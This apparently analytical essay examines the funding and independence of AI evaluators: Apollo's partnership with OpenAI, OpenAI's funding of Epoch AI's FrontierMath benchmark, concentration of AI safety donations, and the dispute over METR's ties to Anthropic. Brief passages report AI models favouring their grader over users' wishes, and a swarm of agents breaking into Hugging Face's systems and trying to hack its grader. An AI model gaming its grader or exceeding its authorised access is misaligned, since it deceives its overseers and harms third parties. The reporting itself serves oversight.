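Apollo's status as a public benefit corporation adds less protection than the name suggests. *AI Governance*, a guide from the investment firm Variant, explains that shareholders of such a corporation elect the board and can drop that status by a simple majority. The corporation must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it can keep the report private and needs no outside review. Weiss (2026), a legal scholar who studied mission-protecting structures at start-ups, is sceptical of them because outsiders appointed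 to defend a mission often lack the leverage or expertise to counterbalance founders and investors. Kokotajlo clearly has the expertise, but his leverage will depend on rules that Apollo has not published, especially on who can remove him.

### Publishing with OpenAI

Apollo also does research with OpenAI. The two tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and in July 2026 they published a study of how models' aims change during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. Developers rarely let outsiders see such versions, so Apollo could hardly have done the study alone.

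The results were unflattering to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises them as showing that models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users or OpenAI's leaders want. The study is therefore a good example of what cooperation can reveal. It is weaker evidence of independence, since OpenAI supplied the material and its staff shared the credit. Joint work also creates a conflict of interest if Apollo helps to test and improve a training method and then assesses the models it produces. Apollo is then partly marking its own work, which accountants try to avoid.

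Apollo advertises its relationship with OpenAI on its homepage, which carries praise from OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Such endorsements are useful to a company looking for customers, but they may worry readers who want Apollo to act as a check on OpenAI.

In November 2026 Apollo and OpenAI agreed on a pilot in which six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. It was meant as a step towards embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators have nearly the same access as employees. Apollo would publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable. Apollo could explain how redactions affected its conclusions. It could use what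 OpenAI employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo could establish it independently.

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Meinke complained that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had earlier said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen of OpenAI called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" and an attempt to influence decisions during negotiations (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and training records, which gave it wide discretion over what to share. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo and judged the access too limited to test the claims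 Apollo was supposed to assess.

The quarrel is the best evidence so far that becoming a company has not made Apollo timid. Apollo publicly criticised a research partner, and probably a paying client, while the two were still negotiating. However, Apollo needs good access to do its job and protect its reputation, so its commercial interest and its mission both favoured speaking out. It would be harder for Apollo to publish a damaging finding about a model OpenAI was about to release while it wanted another contract from OpenAI.

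## Epoch AI and OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI relies mainly on donations, but in 2024 it also took money from OpenAI to build FrontierMath, a benchmark that would test OpenAI's own models. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to compare models. METR refuses money from AI developers, which rules out a deal like Epoch AI's.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, which range from undergraduate level to research questions that can take a specialist days. Every problem has an answer that a computer can check, such as a whole number or a formula, so nobody has to grade a proof. Epoch keeps almost all of the problems unpublished because a model trained on the answers may repeat them. When Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems.

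### What OpenAI paid for

By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $13.2 million in four grants, but FrontierMath needed more money. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, which supplied the money and technical advice. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

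OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It received the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

OpenAI therefore held the questions and most of the answers to a test on which the public would compare it with Google and Anthropic, and those companies could not get the same material. OpenAI promised not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Even without training on them, it could have run the test on dozens of experimental models and kept whichever changes raised the score. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor,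 o1, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

### How the arrangement came out

Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December and advertised a score of 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that Epoch updated its paper the same day with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch did not explain this until January 2025, after one of its contractors complained on the forum LessWrong.

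Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was funding FrontierMath. They had signed non-disclosure agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Some had heard that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Epoch later admitted that its contract with OpenAI had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was involved, so the contract does not fully explain why some knew nothing about the funding.

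At least one contributor, the mathematician Lionel Levine, had guessed from "reading between the lines" that the project had an industry sponsor, with OpenAI the obvious candidate. He drafted an email withdrawing because he thought the project might do more to advance AI than to make it safe, but he never sent it and was later glad he had stayed. His account suggests that the secret was not very well kept and that the sponsor's identity could decide whether someone took part. A mathematician might also accept a lower fee from a nonprofit than from OpenAI.

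Outside critics focused on o3's score. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of staging its presentation to seem closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business terms with Epoch and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, especially with the mathematicians.

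### The held-out problems

Epoch's main remedy was a held-out set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had memorised answers to the other problems should do noticeably worse on these.

Epoch handled the announcement badly. Besiroglu first wrote as though the set already existed. In *bruce's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum user kept a dated record of the statements and noted on 19 January that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had corrected this by saying that Epoch was still developing the set. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI would own these problems too and would see the questions but not the solutions.

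The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the held-out set an illusion. He argued that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, just as Epoch could. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer independently assess o3.

That prediction was mostly wrong. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that both the model and the benchmark had changed since December. *Nobody’s Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks* quotes Epoch's possible explanations for the gap, including that OpenAI may have used more computing time, better software around the model or a different selection of problems (180 in OpenAI's test, 290 in Epoch's). Epoch's result therefore did not show whether the original 25% was right. But Epoch published a much lower figure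 than its client's while it was probably still writing harder problems for that client, which counts in favour of its independence in fact.

In March 2025, a contributor commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* observed that no scores for the held-out set seemed to be public yet. The set contained 53 problems by then, according to a post reproduced by Lightnews, apparently Epoch's own. The post also credited the UK AI Security Institute with funding Epoch's evaluations, so the British government was paying for tests on a benchmark that OpenAI had paid to create.

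Epoch did eventually publish the comparison. It also went further with Tier 4, the harder problems that OpenAI commissioned later, by withholding the questions as well as the solutions for 20 of them. This answers Romer's objection, at least for those 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model:

| Problems | What OpenAI could see | Solved |
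|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, 237 problems | Questions and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, 53 problems | Questions only | 42% |
| Tier 4, 28 problems | Questions and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, 20 problems | Neither | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3, the model did better on problems OpenAI had seen, as it would if it had memorised answers, but in Tier 4 it did better on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch found neither gap statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did at least as well on unseen Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems in two attempts, five of which were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

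These results make crude cheating unlikely, but they cannot rule out a modest advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap between scores on seen and held-out problems would have to reach roughly 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A held-out set also cannot detect whether a developer used the benchmark to choose between experimental models, because doing so would improve scores on seen and unseen problems alike.

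Errors in the problems also distorted the scores. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. In June Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The scores in the table come from the old version, which is another reason not to rely on them heavily.

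The contract prevented Epoch from freely showing the problems to outside mathematicians, but publishing them might not have done much to reduce the errors. One of the few public sample problems contained a nonsensical formula for about four months before a reader told the problem's writer.

### Epoch's other promises and its disclosure page

Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public proactively. It has kept its promise to the public by stating on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It is harder to check what Epoch tells mathematicians when it recruits them.

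Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donor of $70,000 or more, usually with the date and amount. The amounts listed up to October 2026 total about $50 million, roughly 96% of it from Coefficient Giving. One of Coefficient Giving's smallest grants, $70,000 in March 2025, was for improvements to FrontierMath, so a charitable donor helped pay for work on a benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned.

Epoch lists its paid work separately and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. OpenAI appears three times, most recently for an audit of FrontierMath's data. Google DeepMind and xAI have paid for evaluations of their models, and Anthropic has paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark. The European AI Office, the British technology ministry and investors such as Bridgewater have bought advice. METR hired Epoch in 2025 to help build a software engineering benchmark, so METR has used a supplier that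 accepts money from AI developers.

Epoch says that it charges at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors do not subsidise its clients, and that it seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes. But it gives no prices for its paid work. Epoch would clearly be in serious trouble without Coefficient Giving, but readers cannot tell whether it could comfortably lose OpenAI, which matters more when Epoch publishes a score for an OpenAI model. An outside estimate in 2025, based on Epoch's job advertisements, put the cost of creating FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is about right, OpenAI was a large customer, but Epoch could probably have survived without it.

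Epoch also discloses that its diversified investment portfolio includes semiconductor and AI shares. The sums at stake on any one benchmark result must be tiny, but an organisation that measures AI progress would look more independent without a financial interest in it.

### Payment, secrecy and access

The payment itself seems to have done the least harm. Epoch has continued to work openly for OpenAI without a comparable outcry. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025, three months after the controversy and about twice as much as a year earlier. The statistics site Our World in Data still publishes the scores. Its *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) includes a note about OpenAI's funding and access. Some of the mathematicians whom Epoch had not told about the arrangement may feel differently from these institutions.

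OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems harmed the benchmark, and would have done so even if Epoch AI had announced it on the first day. Readers could then have treated OpenAI's record score with caution, but rival developers would still have lacked access to the problems.

Most of the loss of trust in Epoch came from the secrecy. It denied contributors the chance to refuse, and it led the public to believe that o3 had been tested on problems no AI developer had seen. It also made the remaining assurances less believable, because people who had just learned of one undisclosed agreement had little reason to rely on a verbal one. Epoch was partly responsible for the secrecy. OpenAI controlled when the public learned of its funding, but Epoch has said only that it did not clarify the benchmark's ownership and OpenAI's access to it in December.

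OpenAI was able to ask for access to the answers and secrecy about its funding because it was paying for the benchmark. A foundation would have had no use for the answers, and most foundations like to be named. Epoch could have insisted on better terms, as Besiroglu conceded, but it would have had a stronger bargaining position if another funder had been ready to pay.

A grant from Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark, a collection of problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* discloses the grant in its opening line. Because the problems are unsolved, Epoch has no answer key to hand over. It instead sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and has committed to offer that access on uniform terms and never exclusively. By the full launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*,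 but Epoch alone owned the benchmark and any of OpenAI's rivals could buy the same access.

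## How concentrated the funding is

Evaluators differ widely in how much they rely on one donor. Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the donations Epoch AI lists, whereas METR names fifteen supporters, none of them Coefficient Giving. The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines funding across the field by tracing who tested each frontier model and who funded the testers.

### Evaluations in system cards

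The researchers matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. They mapped 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Developers did 68% of these themselves, and outsiders did the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card.

Several developers use the same outside evaluators, such as Apollo Research, and some developers fund evaluators that help them. The study traces much of the money to a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders.

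Even if evaluators were matched with funders at random, some funders would appear more often than others. Researchers usually account for this by randomly reassigning the funding links many times and checking how often the result is as concentrated as the real one. The study found significantly more concentration than chance alone would produce, which makes luck an unlikely explanation but leaves many others. Donors never choose at random, and a few very rich people with a special interest in AI safety would produce the same result without coordinating or doing anything wrong.

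The study can include only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, and many of them, including METR and Apollo, keep a good deal private. It is hard to know which way this biases the result, because an undisclosed donor might be a newcomer, which would make the funding less concentrated than it looks, or a large funder giving through an intermediary, which would make it more concentrated. The number of evaluations is also a poor guide to the amount of money, since an afternoon's test and a two-month investigation can each appear as one entry.

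### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. For donors, this means squaring each donor's share of the budget and adding up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

An evaluator with one donor has an index of 1, and one with a great many small donors has an index close to 0. If an evaluator gets 70% of its budget from one donor and 10% from each of three others, its index is the sum of the squared shares, 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.52. An evaluator with five donors who give 20% each has an index of 5 × 0.04, or 0.20. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would be just as concentrated. For the evaluator with four unequal donors, that number is about two.

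American competition authorities use the index to judge mergers. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains that their 2010 guidelines called a market highly concentrated above 0.25, and that the 2023 guidelines set the threshold for presuming a merger harmful at 0.18. Five equal donors would exceed the newer threshold, but that threshold is meant for companies that might raise prices. An evaluator with five equal donors could lose any one of them and keep 80% of its income, which is more security than most charities have.

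*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) points out that the index captures only direct shares and ignores indirect ties. This weakness matters more for donors. If three of the five equal donors always follow the same adviser, it makes sense to treat them as a single donor giving 60%, which raises the index from 0.20 to 0.44.

### Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, has the most detailed recent figures. It covers eleven grantmakers, whose estimated giving in 2025 totals about $554 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of this, or 72%, and the concentration index for all eleven is 0.54. The estimates for 2026 total about $1.78 billion. Coefficient Giving's own giving more than doubles, but its share falls to 56% and the index falls to 0.38.

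These numbers are rough. Some money appears twice because grantmakers give to one another, and the 2026 estimate for Longview Philanthropy is double the growth in its total over the first half of the year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments at $351 million for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people to work on these problems. That figure would put Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total at about 70%.

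Some estimates are much lower. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient Giving, including its years as Open Philanthropy, has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, "roughly 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding". The dollar figure appears to come from a count of AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database, which made up about 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes. The count stops before 2025, and the article elsewhere wrongly gives it as the total for all causes. The figure is now badly out of date because Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety work in August 2026 alone.

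The article doesn't show how its percentage was calculated, but Coefficient Giving's own figures lead to a similar one. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies an AI safety total of about $450 million to $750 million. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024, which is 22% to 37% of that total.

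Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024) that over half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures. Todd had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Estimate | Period | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | Since 2017 | 30–40% | "All tracked funding", undefined |
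| Derived from Coefficient Giving's climate comparison | 2024 | 22–37% | All AI safety philanthropy |
| Todd | 2024 | Over 50% | All AI safety philanthropy; Good Ventures' money only |
| *AI safety funder bulletin* | 2025 | 72% | Eleven grantmakers |
| *AI safety funder bulletin* | 2026 (expected) | 56% | Mostly the same grantmakers |

The climate comparison probably makes Coefficient Giving's share look too small. The comparison's upper figure of $750 million for 2024 is well above what the bulletin's eleven grantmakers gave in 2025, even after Coefficient Giving doubled its own spending. The $168 million may also leave out some grants for policy work. Coefficient Giving most plausibly accounts for more than half of private donations. Its share would be lower if the total included government research grants and developers' spending on their own safety teams.

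These percentages are not specific to evaluators, which need only a small part of the money. The $15 million that METR hoped to spend in 2026 is about 1.5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI safety that year. A few of the smaller grantmakers could together provide that amount. An evaluator can therefore have a broad set of donors even though one funder dominates the field, but it may have to work harder to find them.

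### Influence without instructions

Coefficient Giving influences the field most directly by helping decide which organisations exist. Its hiring appeal *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes how staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help the new project start quickly. The gaps it lists include "additional specialized third-party auditors" and a credible scorecard of AI companies.

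A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so two people may decide whether a new evaluator gets started. This makes Coefficient Giving fast, which is valuable when models change every few months. For example, it approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. But founders whose ideas don't appeal to those two people have few other places to ask for so much money.

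The funder also affects which tests are available. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for new benchmarks, and British and American government institutes used several of the resulting benchmarks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Open Philanthropy's examples include Cybench, which measures hacking skills, LAB-Bench, which covers biology, and METR's "task families". Some of its money may therefore have paid for tasks that METR uses, although METR does not list it as a supporter. Developers can run such benchmarks too, so a donor's choices may influence even the 68% of evaluations that developers run themselves.

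Applicants adjust to a dominant funder without being told to. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform, who described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." He is not a neutral witness, because Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million. The rejection may have been sensible, since developers later released features similar to Coordinal's. But the behaviour he described is plausible. Someone who wants to test whether chatbots make people emotionally dependent might look at past grants and propose a test of hacking skills instead. This kind of influence is very hard to measure because nobody can count the proposals that people never wrote.

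A dominant funder's mistakes also affect more of the field. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to expand its support for technical safety research as AI improved, and said it was glad a smaller fund had been active there in the meantime. It acknowledged holding a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

### When a funder leaves or fails

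In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It also declined to fund research into whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. The change was small for Good Ventures, but Todd guessed that groups in the areas it no longer funded had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as promising as other applicants to win a grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. The fund gave out more than $19 million in that round, exceeding the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, but funding gaps remained.

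A recipient's income can be erratic even when its funder stays. According to tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, had income of about $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. A charity may record a multi-year grant all at once, so the drop does not necessarily mean that donors had lost interest. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and drew on its savings to do so. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff had recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. An organisation without savings might have had to lay off staff it would later need.

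In February 2022, the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund. For a few months AI safety seemed to have a second very large donor. That November the exchange went bankrupt, its founder's fraud came to light and the fund closed.

Charities lost promised grants they had counted on, and some had to return money they had already received. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss to AI safety at roughly $32 million a year. That figure seems to come from misreading an estimate for grants made between February and August 2022, so the annual loss could have been larger.

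Several small funders appeared after FTX failed. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports $8.5 million to $9.7 million in commitments from four of them for one year, but it is unclear how much of this was new money. One of the new programmes, Lightspeed Grants, got part of its funding from Jaan Tallinn, already one of the field's main donors. FTX's failure therefore left the field even more dependent on its existing donors.

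### Coefficient Giving's other donors

Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce its reliance on Good Ventures. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that money from other donors more than doubled in 2025. These donations were still only about a fifth of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes, and a good part of them probably went to global health, for which it has raised large sums from outside donors. In AI safety, Good Ventures alone was expected to provide about $1 billion in 2026.

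Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, who make their own decisions and would count as fully separate in the index. Their money protects an evaluator if Good Ventures runs into trouble, but it protects less against a shared error of judgement, because many of these donors hear about the same opportunities from the same staff.

Many leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Coefficient Giving points out that such a rule can act as a matching offer. If an evaluator lets Good Ventures supply up to half its budget, every extra dollar from another donor allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. But if another donor withdraws $1 million, the evaluator would also have to turn down $1 million from Good Ventures, losing $2 million in total.

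A Coefficient Giving grantmaker suggested that some organisations still needed funds because they were trying to diversify and money from other donors was scarcer. This was one of several possible reasons the grantmaker gave, without discussing particular groups, when a reader of the hiring appeal asked why groups such as METR and Apollo still needed funds while Coefficient Giving had money it could not spend fast enough.

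Epoch AI, by contrast, is becoming more dependent on Coefficient Giving, whose staff recommended $68 million for it over three years, more than double their support over the previous four. That is about $22.7 million a year, the size of the grant Epoch listed in October 2026. Epoch is using the money to roughly triple its capacity, and Coefficient Giving will become harder to replace as Epoch hires more staff.

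### Donors whose wealth comes from developers

Much of the growth in other funding comes from people and institutions with a stake in AI developers. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 after giving nothing in 2025. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 would be 65% instead of 56%. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder whose praise appears on Apollo's homepage, runs the foundation's programme for this funding.

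Anthropic's founders and employees could eventually give far more. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that these pledges were worth $37.8 billion, using Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion and a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8%. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. One percent of the pledged money would fund METR for 25 years at its hoped-for 2026 budget.

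The money may arrive slowly or not at all. Nobody can enforce the pledges, the shares could lose value, and founders often put off large donations while still running their companies. Much of the money may also go to other causes, such as malaria prevention. It still looks safer than FTX's money, because Anthropic has a real product and revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, charities would not have to return gifts from legitimately earned shares.

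The more serious problem for evaluators is that these donors would own part of a company under evaluation. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who now works at Anthropic, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. If a report on Anthropic were damaging enough to lower its share price, these donors would have less to give, even if none of them threatened the evaluator. Some critics also expect employees to avoid charities that want to slow the industry down.

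Existing donors also have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Good Ventures holds shares in it. An evaluator funded equally by Tallinn, Good Ventures and a group of Anthropic employees would have a concentration index of 0.33, but the wealth of all three would depend partly on Anthropic.

These ties do not always produce lenient verdicts. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has repeatedly lowered the company's score, most recently to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports the ranking and the lowered scores but objects to the arrangement regardless, because Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods.

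METR now refuses gifts from developers' employees, but other AI safety nonprofits, including FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, had no published policy on such gifts when Transformer asked. These gifts are also difficult to refuse when the money passes through an intermediary. Anthropic's employees are likely to give partly through organisations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview, whose staff can choose the recipients of pooled money. METR already lists Longview as a supporter, so it could turn down a cheque from an Anthropic engineer and later receive some of that engineer's money in a Longview grant, without METR or the engineer knowing.

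## The September 2026 dispute over METR's ties to Anthropic

The dispute began with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He also pointed to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

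Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier developer would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei considered the embedded evaluators essential because no company would slow down for long if it couldn't verify that its rivals had too. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and he asked governments to make other developers do the same.

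Amodei named one evaluator, METR, as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Until then, METR's funding had mattered mainly to people who worked in AI safety. If a slowdown was going to depend on METR's judgment, its funding mattered to everyone with a stake in AI, including people who opposed a slowdown. Within days, David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, was publicly questioning METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic. In November, Bak-Coleman extended the complaint to a group of evaluators.

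### Bass's argument

On 14 September Bass posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* had already described AI safety research as dependent on one "funding pipeline". Bass connected the pipeline to the shares of a single company. His argument has four steps:

1. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, which make up most of its portfolio.
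2. Good Ventures is the "overwhelming funder" of a network of AI safety organisations.
3. METR depends on that network for its money, and METR's staff depend on it for their careers.
4. METR therefore cannot afford to harm Anthropic, so nobody should trust its assessments of the company.

Moskovitz did acquire shares in Anthropic when he took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 in order to reinvest the returns. A rise in the value of these shares therefore adds to what the couple can give away rather than to their personal fortune. Bass's argument concerns their giving, however, so the move does not answer it.

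The size of the holding is harder to confirm. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarises the foundation's tax filings up to June 2024, before the couple moved the stake, and gives totals without listing individual investments. The foundation then had assets of $7.94 billion. If those assets had kept the same value, Anthropic shares worth $7.7 billion would now make up about 49% of the total, up from about 6% when the shares were worth $500 million. The other assets have surely changed since, and the "nonprofit vehicle" may be legally separate from the foundation. "About half" is a reasonable guess, and Bass's "majority" may slightly overstate or even understate the share.

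His figure of $7.7 billion is plausible too. Gyges, another critic of METR, calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar business. At that valuation, $7.7 billion would be just under 0.8% of the company. The same percentage would have been worth about $2.9 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, so any estimate of the foundation's exposure can become wrong by billions of dollars within months.

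Bass's second step is broadly right. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, most of Coefficient Giving's $7 billion has come from the couple's fortune, and Coefficient Giving probably provides more than half of private donations to AI safety.

The argument, at least as Bass presented it, fails for METR at the third step. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on METR's list of supporters, and their early grants to ARC could have supplied only a small part of METR's later income. Bass also wrote, falsely, that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no money from developers, although it uses their models for free.

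METR has also become much richer. *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* (Bruno, 2026) reported that METR had announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. That is more than eight times what it spent in 2024, and an organisation with several years' spending in reserve can risk displeasing a donor.

METR generally answers worries about its funding by saying, in *Why donate?*, that it relies on "a wide range of independent donors". The range is wide, but donors who look independent of one another may own shares in the same company. Eric Schmidt, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences is on METR's list, invested in the same 2021 round as Moskovitz. Bass would have had a stronger argument by starting with the donors METR does name and asking each of them what they own.

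Bass's argument also applies better to other organisations. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, including Redwood Research, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces Redwood's grant to Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving. If either Redwood or Epoch assessed Anthropic, the third step of Bass's argument would be largely true.

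### Tallinn and Karnofsky

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, is a clearer example of an Anthropic investor who funds METR. His 2025 grant was less than 1% of what METR raised in six months of 2026. Losing his direct donations would barely affect METR's finances, but METR has not published how much it received in grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he also supports.

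The connection through Holden Karnofsky, a former METR adviser, was personal rather than financial. He was one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives when it made its grants to ARC, and he now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR disclosed the marriage while he was still an adviser.

Karnofsky cannot withhold money from METR, but he helped its staff when they were starting out, and they may find it uncomfortable to publish something damaging about a company run partly by his family. Gyges adds that METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and that several of its prominent employees once held prominent positions at Coefficient Giving. These links support Bass's point about careers better than anything in the accounts supports his point about money. A researcher who expects to spend twenty years moving between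 METR, Coefficient Giving and Anthropic has reasons to stay on good terms with all three.

### What a fall in the share price would cost

Bass did not estimate how strong the financial incentive would be. A simple calculation helps. Suppose that a donor gives in proportion to its assets. An evaluator's loss when a developer's shares fall is then:

share of budget lost = donor's share of the budget × share of the donor's assets in the stock × fall in the stock

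Suppose a donor provides 30% of an evaluator's budget and holds 60% of its assets in the developer's stock. If the stock falls by 50%, the donor loses 30% of its assets. If it cuts its grant by the same proportion, the evaluator loses 9% of its budget (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50). A loss of that size would hurt, but most charities could survive it.

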